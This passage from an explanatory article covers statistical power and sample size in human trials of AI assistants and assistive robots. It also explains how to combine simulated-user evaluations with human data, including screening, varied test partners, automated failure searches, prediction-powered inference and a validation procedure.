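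A common mistake is to count games as if they were people. If 16 people each played 20 games per condition and researchers analyzed them as 320 independent pairs, they would calculate a standard error of about 1.05 points instead of the correct 2.2. If the assistant had no effect on average but helped some people and hindered others, they would find a significant effect about 35% of the time instead of 5%.

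The simplest remedy is to average each person's games in each condition and compare the 16 pairs of averages. A mixed model does the same job more flexibly, and can handle people who played different numbers of games:

$$y_{ij}=\mu+p_i+(a+b_i)\,x_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is person $i$'s score in game $j$, $\mu$ is the average score without the assistant, and $p_i$ is how far person $i$'s own average without the assistant is from $\mu$. The term $x_{ij}$ is 1 if the person had the assistant in that game and 0 otherwise. The assistant's average effect is $a$, and $b_i$ is how much its effect on person $i$ differs from $a$. The last term is noise. Researchers sometimes include $p_i$ but leave out $b_i$, which assumes that everyone benefits equally. In this example, that would produce as many false alarms as leaving out both terms.

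The same reasoning applies to tasks. In the τ-bench study with participants from four countries, everyone's tasks came from the same set of 18. More conversations about those 18 tasks would give a more precise estimate of the agent's success on them, but wouldn't show how well it does on other tasks.

### Success rates need many conversations

A success or failure contains less information than a score on a fine scale. If the true success rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, each assistant needs

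$$n=7.85\times\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent conversations. To separate 65% from 70%, this gives $7.85\times(0.2275+0.21)/0.0025$, or about 1,374 conversations per assistant. Separating 65% from 85% takes only 70.

Few human trials of chat assistants are large enough to detect a five-point difference in success rate. The largest human collection on τ-bench has 495 conversations, all with one agent. Divided between two agents, that many conversations would be enough to distinguish a 65% success rate from one of about 76%. In the live test in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, the two agents' success rates were about 7 points apart. Detecting a real gap of that size would have taken about 725 chats per agent, but the test had only 239 in total, so its power was roughly 20%. Comparing the agents on the same tasks increases power somewhat, but having each person hold several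 chats can reduce it.

### Guessing the size of the effect

All these formulas require the size of the effect, which is what the trial is supposed to measure. Wang, Eiselmayer and colleagues (2020), in *Argus*, describe this paradox and present a program for comparing guesses about the effect size. Some researchers calculate the sample size for both the largest effect they can reasonably hope for and the smallest one that would matter in practice. The second is often the better basis for a decision. If a company wouldn't release an assistant that saved less than 5% of users' time, its trial doesn't need to detect a saving of 1%.

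Each additional participant adds less power than the one before. For a within-subject effect of 0.5, power is about 52% with 16 people, 81% with 32, and 93% with 48, so the first 16 extra people add 29 percentage points and the next 16 add only about 12.

A study can report power above 90% only because it assumed an optimistic effect size. Ren and Belpaeme (2024), in *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour*, had 38 people play a game of risk in four conditions, some of which involved touching a small humanoid robot. They assumed an effect size of 0.25, which is conventionally considered medium for this kind of test, and reported a power of 96.2%. If the effect were half as large and everything else stayed the same, the power would be about 40%.

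Effect sizes from one design can also mislead researchers who are planning another. In *VID2REAL HRI*, Hauser, Chan and colleagues (2024) studied how a four-legged robot should ask a passerby to open a door. Online, 385 people each watched four videos, in which the robot waited silently, spoke, turned its head, or combined speech with head movement, and rated the robot's social intelligence. From these ratings, the researchers calculated that a street trial comparing silence with combined speech and head movement would need 22 people for 95% power. Comparing head movement alone with speech alone would need 6,902.

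The contrast between 22 and 6,902 shows which comparison is worth attempting. But 22 is probably too low, because the ratings came from people who saw every video, while each person on the street would meet the robot only once. *Small, Medium, Large?* (Ortloff, Martius and colleagues, 2025) warns against directly comparing effect sizes from these two designs. The averages and standard deviations in the video study imply a between-subject effect of about 0.93. With that effect, 95% power would require around 30 people in each group, or 60 in total.

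### How large published studies are

Studies in human-computer interaction often have small samples. Caine (2016), in *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*, counted the participants in papers from the 2014 edition of CHI, the field's main conference. Among the 560 studies that reported a sample size, the most common size was 12 and the median was 18. Seventy percent had fewer than 30 participants. With extreme cases removed, in-person experiments averaged 17 people if everyone tried every condition and 26 if they didn't.

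Caine gives the power of a within-subject experiment with 17 people as 49% for a large effect. That figure matches $d=0.5$, which is conventionally a medium effect. For a large effect, $d=0.8$, the power would be about 87%. These experiments were therefore better at finding large effects than Caine's figure suggests, but they would have missed medium ones about half the time.

More recent samples appear to be larger. Ortloff and colleagues analyzed CHI papers from 2019 to 2023 and found median sample sizes of 28.5 for within-subject and 50 for between-subject comparisons. These figures aren't directly comparable with Caine's, because Caine also counted interviews and other qualitative studies, while Ortloff and colleagues included only papers that reported usable effect sizes.

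Fifty people in two equal groups are enough to detect an effect of about 0.79, which corresponds to a correlation, $r$, of at least 0.37 between the condition and the result. The median $r$ was 0.27 in the middle third of the published between-subject effects, so a typical trial was too small to detect a typical effect reliably. Ortloff and colleagues also cite an earlier count in which only 5 of 519 experimental papers at CHI used power analysis. Researchers may most often choose a sample size by following what others have done. Wang and colleagues mention a rule of thumb of at least 12 people, but 12 people give a power of only about 35% for an effect of 0.5.

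Evidence from robotics is patchier. *Personality in Healthcare Human Robot Interaction (H-HRI)* (Esterwood and Robert, 2020) reviews 18 studies of how the personality of a person or robot affects their interaction in healthcare. The studies averaged 44.7 participants, and Esterwood and Robert warn that low power can hide real differences. Their review covers a narrow topic, and the shared-control trials with joysticks and flight games were smaller, mostly with 12 to 17 people.

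### Why small studies exaggerate

Low power hides real effects and makes the effects that reach significance look too large. Suppose an assistant has a true effect of 0.3, and many teams each test it with 16 people. The standard error is $1/\sqrt{16}=0.25$, so a team needs an estimate above 0.49 for a significant result in the right direction. About 22% of the teams will get one, and their estimates will average about 0.63, more than twice the true effect. If journals publish only those results, the published studies will appear to agree with each other, but all of them will overstate the effect.

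The error then affects the sample size of the next trial. A researcher who relied on the estimate of 0.63 would recruit 20 people, but detecting the true effect of 0.3 takes 88. Wang and colleagues warn about this problem when researchers use a small pilot study to choose a sample size. Ortloff and colleagues found that CHI papers with fewer participants tended to report larger effects. This fits the explanation, although some papers may also have reported effect sizes only for their significant results.

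Testing many outcomes adds another source of false positives. Suppose an assistant makes no difference to anything, and researchers test 12 independent outcomes, such as time, errors and ten questionnaire items. The chance that at least one will be significant is

$$1-0.95^{12}=46\%$$

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, giving a threshold of 0.42% for each test here. This keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at or below 5%, but a within-subject trial then needs 55 people instead of 32 to detect an effect of 0.5 on any one outcome. Choosing a single main outcome before the trial avoids the need for the extra participants.

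Correcting for multiple comparisons can change a conclusion. The four robot behaviors in the video study form six pairs, so Hauser and colleagues required $p<0.0083$ for each pair. Adding head movement to speech slightly increased people's stated willingness to help, with $p=0.035$. This result missed the corrected threshold but would have been significant in a study of only those two behaviors.

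### When a trial finds no difference

In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) planned their trial with a power analysis but found no clear preference. They tested ways of improving a chat assistant's theory of mind, its ability to work out what a user thinks, feels and wants. In simulated tests of emotional support, some methods brought small but significant gains. For example, prompting GPT-4o to anticipate the user's needs raised its average score on one test from 7.37 to 7.58.

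The researchers then recruited 100 people. Each chose a topic, such as a breakup or trouble sleeping, and had a three-round conversation. In every round, the participant ranked anonymous replies from several versions of the same model, and the conversation continued from the top-ranked reply. Half the participants compared four versions of GPT-4o, and the other half compared five versions of Llama 3.1.

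To measure how far the rankings agreed, Gong and colleagues used Kendall's $W$, which is 1 if everyone gives the same ranking and 0 if every version has the same average rank. The test statistic for $n$ people and $k$ versions is

$$\chi^2=n(k-1)W$$

The power analysis assumed $W=0.10$, a weak but noticeable level of agreement, and showed that the study needed 37 people in the first group and 30 in the second. Each group had 50, and the observed values of $W$ were 0.015 ($p=0.52$) and 0.004 ($p=0.94$). If 50 people ranked the replies at random, $W$ would average $1/50=0.02$, so the participants agreed no more than they would by chance.

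This is good evidence against a preference as strong as the one the trial was designed to find. It doesn't show that the versions are equally good for each person, because $W$ is also close to zero if people have strong preferences that cancel out. Participants' comments suggest some of this happened, since some wanted sympathy before advice and others found the sympathy long-winded. The trial also couldn't reveal an advantage that builds up over several turns, because no version conducted a whole conversation by itself.

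Gong and colleagues also defend their sample by noting that it is larger than most at CHI. Caine warns against relying on this argument alone, because a common sample size can still be wrong for a particular question.

To conclude that two assistants are practically the same, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, $m$, the largest difference they would be willing to ignore. They then test whether the difference is below $m$ and, separately, whether it is above $-m$. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. When the assistants really are identical, a within-subject trial with 80% power needs

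$$n\approx\frac{8.56}{m^2}$$

where $m$ is in standard deviations. Showing that a difference is smaller than 0.5 takes 35 people, and showing that it is smaller than 0.2 takes 215. METR's second result for its returning developers wasn't significant, but the interval included time savings of up to 38%, so it would be absurd to conclude that AI made no difference.

### A 25-person study with a Bayesian analysis

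A Bayesian analysis gives a probability distribution for the size of an effect, based on the data and the researchers' earlier beliefs. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (Campos and Adorno, 2024) tested whether an artificial agent helps people more if it adds cues such as gaze and facial expressions to its spoken instructions. The researchers treat effects between −0.1 and 0.1 as practically zero. They accept that there is no difference if the most credible 95% of the distribution lies inside this range, and that there is one if it lies entirely outside. If it overlaps the edge, they need more data.

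In the first experiment, 26 people completed two tasks with a virtual agent on a screen. The credible effects on completion time extended to almost 0.5 in either direction, and the researchers said they couldn't reach a conclusion. Yet in their general conclusions they wrote that the cues improved people's impressions of the agent but not their performance, which treats an unclear result as evidence of no effect. With 26 people, the interval for an outcome like time is nearly 0.8 wide, while the region they treated as zero is 0.2 wide. They would have needed at least 385 people to fit the interval inside that region.

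In the second experiment, 25 people copied sequences of colored blocks with help from a humanoid robot. The easy version had four colors and the difficult version had eight. The extra cues reduced errors in the difficult version, and the probability that the effect was larger than 0.1 was 96.7%. Campos and Adorno then simulated 1,000 new trials based on their results. The whole 95% interval for the effect was above 0.1 in only 41% of those trials.

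The 96.7% is a measure of how strongly the data support a benefit, while the 41% is how often a new trial of the same size would meet the strict criterion if the estimated effects were right. A study's power depends on the outcome being measured. The 41% applies only to errors in the difficult task, and power for the other outcomes in this experiment ranged from 0.5% to 90.3%.

Power calculated after a trial is based on the effect the trial found, so if that effect is exaggerated, the power is too. Wang and colleagues advise against using such calculations to interpret a result. An interval for the effect gives the same information more directly.

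### Adding participants during a trial

Recruiting a few more people and testing again when a result is close to significant increases the chance of a false positive. If researchers test after every tenth participant and stop as soon as $p<0.05$, an assistant with no effect will appear to have one about 14% of the time by the fiftieth participant.

A sequential design allows early stopping without this problem by fixing the number of tests in advance and making each one stricter. For example, researchers can plan for 36 people and test after 18 and again after 36, requiring $p<0.0294$ both times. This keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. If the true effect is 0.5, the trial has about 80% power and stops halfway about 48% of the time. It needs 27 people on average, compared with 32 for a trial with a single test, but it needs all 36 when it doesn't stop early. Trials that stop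 early also tend to overestimate the effect, because results that are high by chance make stopping more likely.

Bayesian researchers can update their estimate after every participant, and the stopping rule doesn't change how they calculate it. But if they stop as soon as the result favors the assistant, they will still report more false successes over many trials. A safer rule is to continue until the interval is narrow enough, whichever assistant is ahead. To estimate a within-subject effect to within 0.25, they would need about 62 people.

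Campos and Adorno point out that researchers can use the results of one Bayesian study as the starting beliefs for the next. This can reduce the number of new participants needed, but it also carries over any exaggeration in the first study's results. Starting beliefs that come from simulated people carry over the simulator's errors in the same way.

### When a small study is enough

Caine objects to rejecting studies just because their samples are "too small". Studies do not become valid at a particular sample size, and each additional participant adds a little value. The question is whether the sample is large enough for the conclusion the researchers want to draw.

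A small sample can be enough when the effect is large. In Hauser and colleagues' trial at the real door, 11 of 13 people opened it after the robot spoke and turned its head, compared with 1 of 13 when it waited silently ($p<0.001$). The same 26 people gave much weaker evidence of a difference in rated social intelligence, which was only just significant ($p=0.047$), as one might expect if 22 people had been too low an estimate of the sample needed.

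When a group of users is too small for a large trial, researchers can instead measure each person many times. In the earlier example, about 91 games in each condition would be enough to detect a 5-point benefit for one person, though the result might not apply to anyone else. If benefits in that example are normally distributed around the 5-point average with a standard deviation of 8, about 27% of people are worse off with the assistant. But someone choosing a robot arm for their own wheelchair needs to know whether it helps them, and a trial with only that person can show this.

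Tests of early prototypes also need fewer participants, because developers are looking for faults, not yet measuring a benefit. If a fault affects a share $q$ of users, the chance of seeing it at least once among $n$ people is $1-(1-q)^n$. A test with five people therefore has about an 87% chance of revealing a fault that affects one user in three. Erickson and colleagues needed only informal tests with a few lab members to find that their care robots couldn't cope with people who leaned or sat at a different height.

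Researchers often call such tests pilot studies, but the term has several meanings. *What Do We Mean by “Pilot Study”* (2026) notes that other fields have formal definitions and reporting checklists for pilot and feasibility studies, while human-computer interaction has hardly any. A paper should therefore state whether its pilot was meant to check the equipment, look for faults or estimate an effect, because a handful of people is rarely enough to estimate an effect.

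A small test is also poor evidence that a rare fault doesn't exist. If 12 people use a feeding robot without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as 22% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). To bring that limit below 1%, 299 people would have to use the robot without an accident.

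## Using simulated and human trials together

A developer with 20 versions of an assistant can run thousands of simulated games with each one but can test only a few of them on people. The usual way to combine the two is screening, in which the developer tests all 20 in simulation and runs a human trial with the versions that scored best.

Suppose the real scores of the 20 versions have a standard deviation of 5 points, and a mediocre simulator adds an independent error with the same standard deviation to each score. On average, the version with the top simulated score will have a real score 6.6 points above that of a typical version. If the developer instead tests the top five on people and keeps the winner, the expected gain rises to nearly 9 points, assuming human trials measure each version exactly. Testing all 20 on people would raise it to 9.3 points.

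This calculation assumes that the simulator's errors are independent. If the simulator scores a whole kind of assistant too low, such as those that follow a fixed routine, the best version may be among the 15 left out of the human trial. The trial can't reveal this because it tests only the top five.

The top five are also a poor sample for checking the simulator's accuracy. Across all 20 versions, simulated and real scores correlate at 0.71. Among the top five, the correlation is only about 0.45 because their simulated scores are similar, so a developer who looked only at those five would underrate the simulator.

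The human trial should therefore include some versions that did badly in simulation. If 3 of the 15 rejected versions are really better than the winner, three picked at random will include at least one of them about half the time. Picking rejected versions that work differently from the top five, or that two simulators rank differently, is probably better than picking at random. Strouse and colleagues had people play with a version of their Overcooked agent that had already done badly with the proxy, and it did badly with people too.

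Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination*, compared kitchens instead of assistants, choosing kitchens from both ends of the simulated range. A program generated new Overcooked kitchens and simulated the same robot working with a scripted cook in each one. Then 27 people played with the robot in 12 of these kitchens. In simulation, the robot and the cook had shared the work evenly in three of the kitchens, shared it unevenly in three, worked together smoothly in three, and worked together poorly in three.

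Three of the five predicted differences appeared in the trial with people: how evenly the players divided the ingredients, how evenly they divided the deliveries, and how much of the time both were active. The division of plates did not differ significantly. Neither did the time the players spent stuck, because people quickly gave way to the robot. Before the trial, the researchers had made the scripted cook act at random on some steps to see which predictions would hold. With up to 10% random actions, time spent stuck was the most stable measure. Adding random actions was a poor check here because people get out of the way deliberately.

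Screening also fails if the simulator passes too many useless changes. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Cui and colleagues that repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with language models as participants. Depending on the model, the simulated participants reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found with people, but they also showed significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. If 10 of 100 possible changes to an assistant really helped, a simulator with both these rates would pass 8 useful changes and 75 useless ones, so only about one in ten of the changes it passed would help, the same proportion as if they were chosen at random.

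Some of those 83% may be real effects that the original experiments were too small to detect. Ranking the changes by the size of their simulated benefit should also work better than accepting every statistically significant one. Hullman and colleagues warn that such a ranking is less precise than it looks, and suggest that laboratories publish their simulated results alongside the final human results so that others can learn how imprecise it is.

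### Testing with varied partners

A single simulated person, however typical, can't show how an assistant copes with unusual people. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tests cooking agents with a deliberately varied group of partners. ZSC stands for zero-shot coordination, which means working with a partner without practicing together first.

Like Yu, Gao and colleagues, they give each partner a private reward, which here favors or penalizes up to three events, such as picking up a dish. The partner also earns the ordinary game reward so that it doesn't sabotage the game. A teammate that earns only the ordinary reward trains alongside each partner and becomes approximately its best response. This produces up to 194 candidate partners, not counting those that never deliver a soup.

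Many of these candidates require the same skills from a teammate. One cook may love onions and another hate dishes, but if the best way to help both is to fetch dishes, testing with both adds little. Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore select partners whose best responses differ. They count how often each event occurs in a best response's games, which gives a list of numbers $\theta_i$, and look for the group of partners with the largest determinant of the matrix

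$$K_{ij}=\theta_i\cdot\theta_j$$

For two partners whose vectors $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ have length 1, the determinant is $1-(\theta_1\cdot\theta_2)^2$. It is 0 if the best responses behave identically and 1 if they have nothing in common. The final group has 20 or 30 partners, depending on the kitchen, and includes half-trained versions to represent less skilled players.

An agent's score with each partner is a fraction of what the partner's best response achieves. Suppose an agent earns 30 points with a slow partner whose best response earns 40, and 100 with a fast partner whose best response earns 200. The fractions are 0.75 and 0.5, so the agent is adapting better to the slow partner, although it earns fewer points. The overall score averages the middle half of these fractions. This makes it stable but discards the worst quarter of the results, so an agent's complete failure with a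 few kinds of people may not lower the score. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting the spread as well, but the range they suggest also covers only the middle half.

For comparison with this test, 145 participants with valid results each played with seven agents in two kitchens. The table shows how closely the rankings from three kinds of test partner matched the human ranking of five of these agents, where 1 is perfect agreement.

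| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Varied partners | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Human proxy | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The varied partners matched people's ranking of the agents as well as the proxy did in one kitchen and better in the other, without using any recordings of people. But one of the five agents had trained by Yu, Gao and colleagues' method, with partners much like the test partners. In Counter Circuit, this agent ranked first with both the varied partners and people, and third with the proxy. The similarity therefore caused no error in its rank there, but it makes the test less independent. Without that agent, the varied partners give the same ranking as people in both kitchens, and the proxy's only error is to swap two agents in Counter Circuit.

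The designer also has to think of the relevant events, and including a type of partner in the group doesn't show how common such people are. Varied partners are therefore better for testing whether an assistant can adapt than for predicting its average score.

### Searching for failures

A developer can also have a program search for situations in which an assistant fails. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) describes a search for the worst case under each of many conditions. Finding only the single worst case isn't very useful, because it will probably involve someone who keeps pushing a joystick the wrong way.

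They tested a robot arm that infers from joystick movements which of two bottles a person wants. Each scenario specifies the bottles' positions and five sideways deviations, each up to 5 centimeters, in the simulated person's path. The program sorts scenarios into a grid of 2,500 cells, with 25 levels of distance between the bottles and 100 levels of deviation from the ideal path. It begins with 100 random scenarios, then repeatedly makes a slightly changed copy of a stored scenario and simulates it. The new scenario goes into its cell if the cell is empty or the robot takes longer than in the scenario already there. After 10,000 simulations, which took about 20 minutes on a computer running 100 in parallel, the search had filled 63% of the grid, compared with 48% for random scenarios.

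As expected, the robot often went to the wrong bottle when the bottles were close together and the person steered badly. But it also failed when the person steered almost perfectly, if one bottle stood directly behind the other. The robot stopped at the first bottle and stayed there, because its program rated any object as a much more likely target once the robot came close to it. When Fontaine and Nikolaidis removed the part of the program that caused this, the robot reached the correct bottle.

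The simulated person contributed to this failure by pushing the joystick more gently near each point on the path, which let the robot's own movement cancel the command. A real person could free the robot by pushing as hard as possible, though they would have to work against its movement. Fontaine and Nikolaidis reproduced some of the failures on a real arm with real joystick input. This shows that the failures can happen outside the simulator, but not how often. They suggest placing objects in the same positions for a group of participants and seeing whether the participants' actions cause the failure.

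In *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023) extended the search to longer tasks by training a neural network to predict which scenarios would go badly, which reduced the number of full simulations they needed. They recreated four failures by having a person copy the simulated person's movements in front of a real robot. In one, the robot set off toward an object that the person also wanted, did not detect the conflict until late, and had to go all the way back to another object. Bhatt and colleagues explain that finding such failures by letting people use the robot freely would take a very large number of participants, because the failures are rare. If a failure happens in 1 of 1,000 uses, a 95% chance of seeing it requires about 3,000 uses.

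The most useful failures to find are those that people are likely to cause, so a robot that fails with someone who moves normally is a bigger concern than one that fails only with someone who moves strangely. In *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, He, Erickson and colleagues (2023) train simulated people to make a robot fail while a second program judges how human their movements look. Varying the weight given to causing failures and to looking human produces a range of simulated people, from natural ones who cause little trouble to strange ones who cause a lot.

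### Correcting simulated results with human ones

Running more simulations can make an estimate of an assistant's average score with people more precise without making it more accurate. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) calculates that 1,000 simulated answers would detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations more than 99.9% of the time. By the same formula, 100 human answers would detect it about 52% of the time. But if the real effect were zero and the simulator had a bias of that size, the 1,000 simulated answers would produce a false positive more than 99.9% of the time.

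Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small human sample to remove this bias. In its simplest form, it averages many simulated outcomes and subtracts the simulator's average overestimate on the tasks that people also tried. Suppose an assistant succeeds in 78% of 10,000 simulated conversations. On 100 tasks that people also tried, it succeeded 80% of the time in simulation and 66% with people. The simulator overestimated success on those tasks by 14 points, so the corrected estimate is 64%. This is slightly below the human result because those 100 tasks were a little easier than average in simulation.

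The general version, as Hullman and colleagues give it, multiplies the adjustment by a weight, $\lambda$:

$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}Y_i-\lambda\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}f_i-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde f_j\right)$$

Here $Y_i$ is the human outcome in case $i$, $f_i$ is the simulated outcome in the same case, and the $\tilde f_j$ are simulated outcomes in $N$ further cases. With $\lambda=0$ the estimate is the human average, and with $\lambda=1$ it is the full correction in the example. If the two sets of cases are independent, the variance is

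$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\sigma_Y^2-2\lambda r\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f+\lambda^2\sigma_f^2}{n}+\frac{\lambda^2\sigma_f^2}{N}$$

where $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of human and simulated outcomes, and $r$ is their correlation from case to case. With unlimited simulation the last term disappears. The best weight is then $\lambda=r\sigma_Y/\sigma_f$, which gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\sigma_Y^2\,(1-r^2)}{n}$$

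The human average alone has a variance of $\sigma_Y^2/n$, so the $n$ human cases now give the same precision as $n/(1-r^2)$ human cases would alone. This is $1.96\,n$ when $r=0.7$, almost twice as many, but only $1.10\,n$ when $r=0.3$. Ten simulated cases for every human one are enough for most of this benefit, giving $1.80\,n$ at $r=0.7$.

The weight matters when the simulator is weak. If human and simulated outcomes vary equally and their correlation $r$ is 0.3, using the full correction reduces the effective sample size from $n$ to $0.71\,n$, which is worse than ignoring the simulator. Developers also have to estimate $r$. With 30 human cases and an observed correlation of 0.3, the true value could be from about −0.07 to 0.60.

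Using a correlation between group averages for $r$ would be a mistake. In *SimulatorArena*, the correlation in tutoring was 0.77 across groups of conversations but 0.36 across individual ones. These are rank correlations, so they are only a rough guide, but the first would give a human sample worth $2.5\,n$ and the second $1.15\,n$.

Averaging raises the correlation because it removes the differences between individuals that the simulator can't predict. Suppose real differences between groups have a variance of 1, the simulator captures them perfectly, and human and simulated outcomes each have independent noise with a variance of 9. The correlation is $1/(1+9)=0.10$ between individual cases and $1/(1+9/17)=0.65$ between averages of 17 cases, although the simulator is no better. The uncertainty of a human average comes from those same individual differences, so the formula must use the correlation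 between individual cases.

The correlation can be lower still when the aim is to compare two assistants. If each person tries both, $Y_i$ is the difference between that person's two scores, and $f_i$ has to predict this difference. A simulator may predict well which tasks are hard, but task difficulty largely cancels out of the difference when both assistants face the same task.

### Gains so far, and objections

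Hullman and colleagues describe two applications from 2025, both with modest gains. Broska and colleagues added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas, which raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. Krsteski and colleagues used 100 human responses to correct simulated answers to two large social surveys, and gained up to 14%. If the formula for an average applies, gains of this size correspond to an $r$ of about 0.35. In other research, the sizes of simulated and human effects had a correlation of roughly 0.85 in one large set of experiments and 0.5 in another. Anyone who used 0.85 as $r$ would have expected the sample to be as informative as one with 3.6 times as many people.

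These applications involved survey answers and moral choices, not people working with an assistant. *SimulatorArena* gives a rough idea of whether the method would save money there. Ten simulated conversations for each of its 909 human ones would cost about $860. With an $r$ of 0.36, they would add about 13% to the value of the human data, or roughly $1,300, since those data cost $10,000. The method would therefore save a little money if a suitable simulator already exists, but not if the developer has to spend another $50,000 finding one.

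*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) measures how many human examples another program would need to train on to predict people as well as the language model does. This is different from effective sample size, though the two are easy to confuse. The number could be in the thousands even if the model adds little to a human trial, because a program trained on thousands of examples may still predict individuals poorly.

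The correction works only if the human and simulated cases come from the same population and the simulator has not trained on the human cases. It removes the simulator's bias but not the bias from unrepresentative participants. If the human data come from 100 patient crowd workers, the corrected estimate describes people like them. Hullman and colleagues mention a 2025 method by Guerdan and colleagues that also adjusts for unrepresentative participants and remains valid if either its model of who took part or its model of the outcomes is correct.

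They also ask whether researchers still need the simulation once they have enough human data to estimate the bias reliably. Given the gains reported so far, the answer will often be no. Simulation could be worthwhile when each extra participant is very expensive, as in a trial of a robot for people with a rare disability, but such trials also have the fewest cases from which to estimate $r$.

They object mainly to the more common practice of showing that simulated and human results agree in one setting and then relying on simulation alone in another. Even accurate predictions can lead to a wrong conclusion if their errors are related to what the researchers are comparing. In an example by Egami and colleagues, predicted labels were 90% accurate, yet the estimate was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. A simulated user could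 cause the same problem by being slightly too satisfied with one assistant and slightly too critical of another.

Agreement in the first setting may also come from memorization if the language model's training data included the tasks and human answers. Hullman and colleagues cite a review in which only one of 53 studies had compared language models with people on new scenarios.

### A validation procedure

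The following steps would let a developer use simulation for most tests while checking whether its results hold for people.

1. **Define the tasks and draw a random sample for people.** The full list might contain 500 tasks, of which people try 60. Random selection allows the developer to generalize from the 60 to the rest of the list, even if the language model has seen some of them. Picking the tasks on which simulation looks most convincing would not.

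2. **Divide the human data in two before looking at it.** Use one part to choose prompts, settings and weights, and the other only to check the final simulator. Otherwise, trying many versions will produce agreement by chance. With five assistants, a random ranking has a correlation of at least 0.9 with the human one about 4% of the time. A developer who tries 20 worthless simulators has a 57% chance of finding at least one that agrees this well. All of a person's results should stay in the same part, and the second part should include an assistant that played no role in the tuning, since the simulator's purpose is to test new ones.

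3. **Run several simulators that work differently,** such as a scripted user, a model trained on recorded people and a prompted language model. Agreement between them isn't proof, because they can share a flaw, but a pair of assistants that they rank differently is a good candidate for the human trial.

4. **Test assistants from the whole simulated range on people.** Include the best few, some that did badly and, if the question is whether the assistant helps at all, people working without it. Keep the tasks, the assistants and the scoring the same as in simulation, so that only the user changes.

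5. **Find out how well people agree with other people.** Zhou and colleagues had three separate groups attempt the same τ-bench tasks, which showed how much two sets of human results differ by chance. If two groups of participants rank the assistants with a correlation of 0.8, a simulator that reaches 0.75 is doing about as well as anyone could expect.

6. **Report whether the ranking held, including the failures.** Six assistants form 15 pairs, and a human trial may be large enough to separate only nine of them. The developer should state how many of those nine the simulator ordered correctly, which ones it got wrong and by how much, and leave the other six pairs undecided. The report should also name the version of every simulator and assistant, because a new version of either can change the result.
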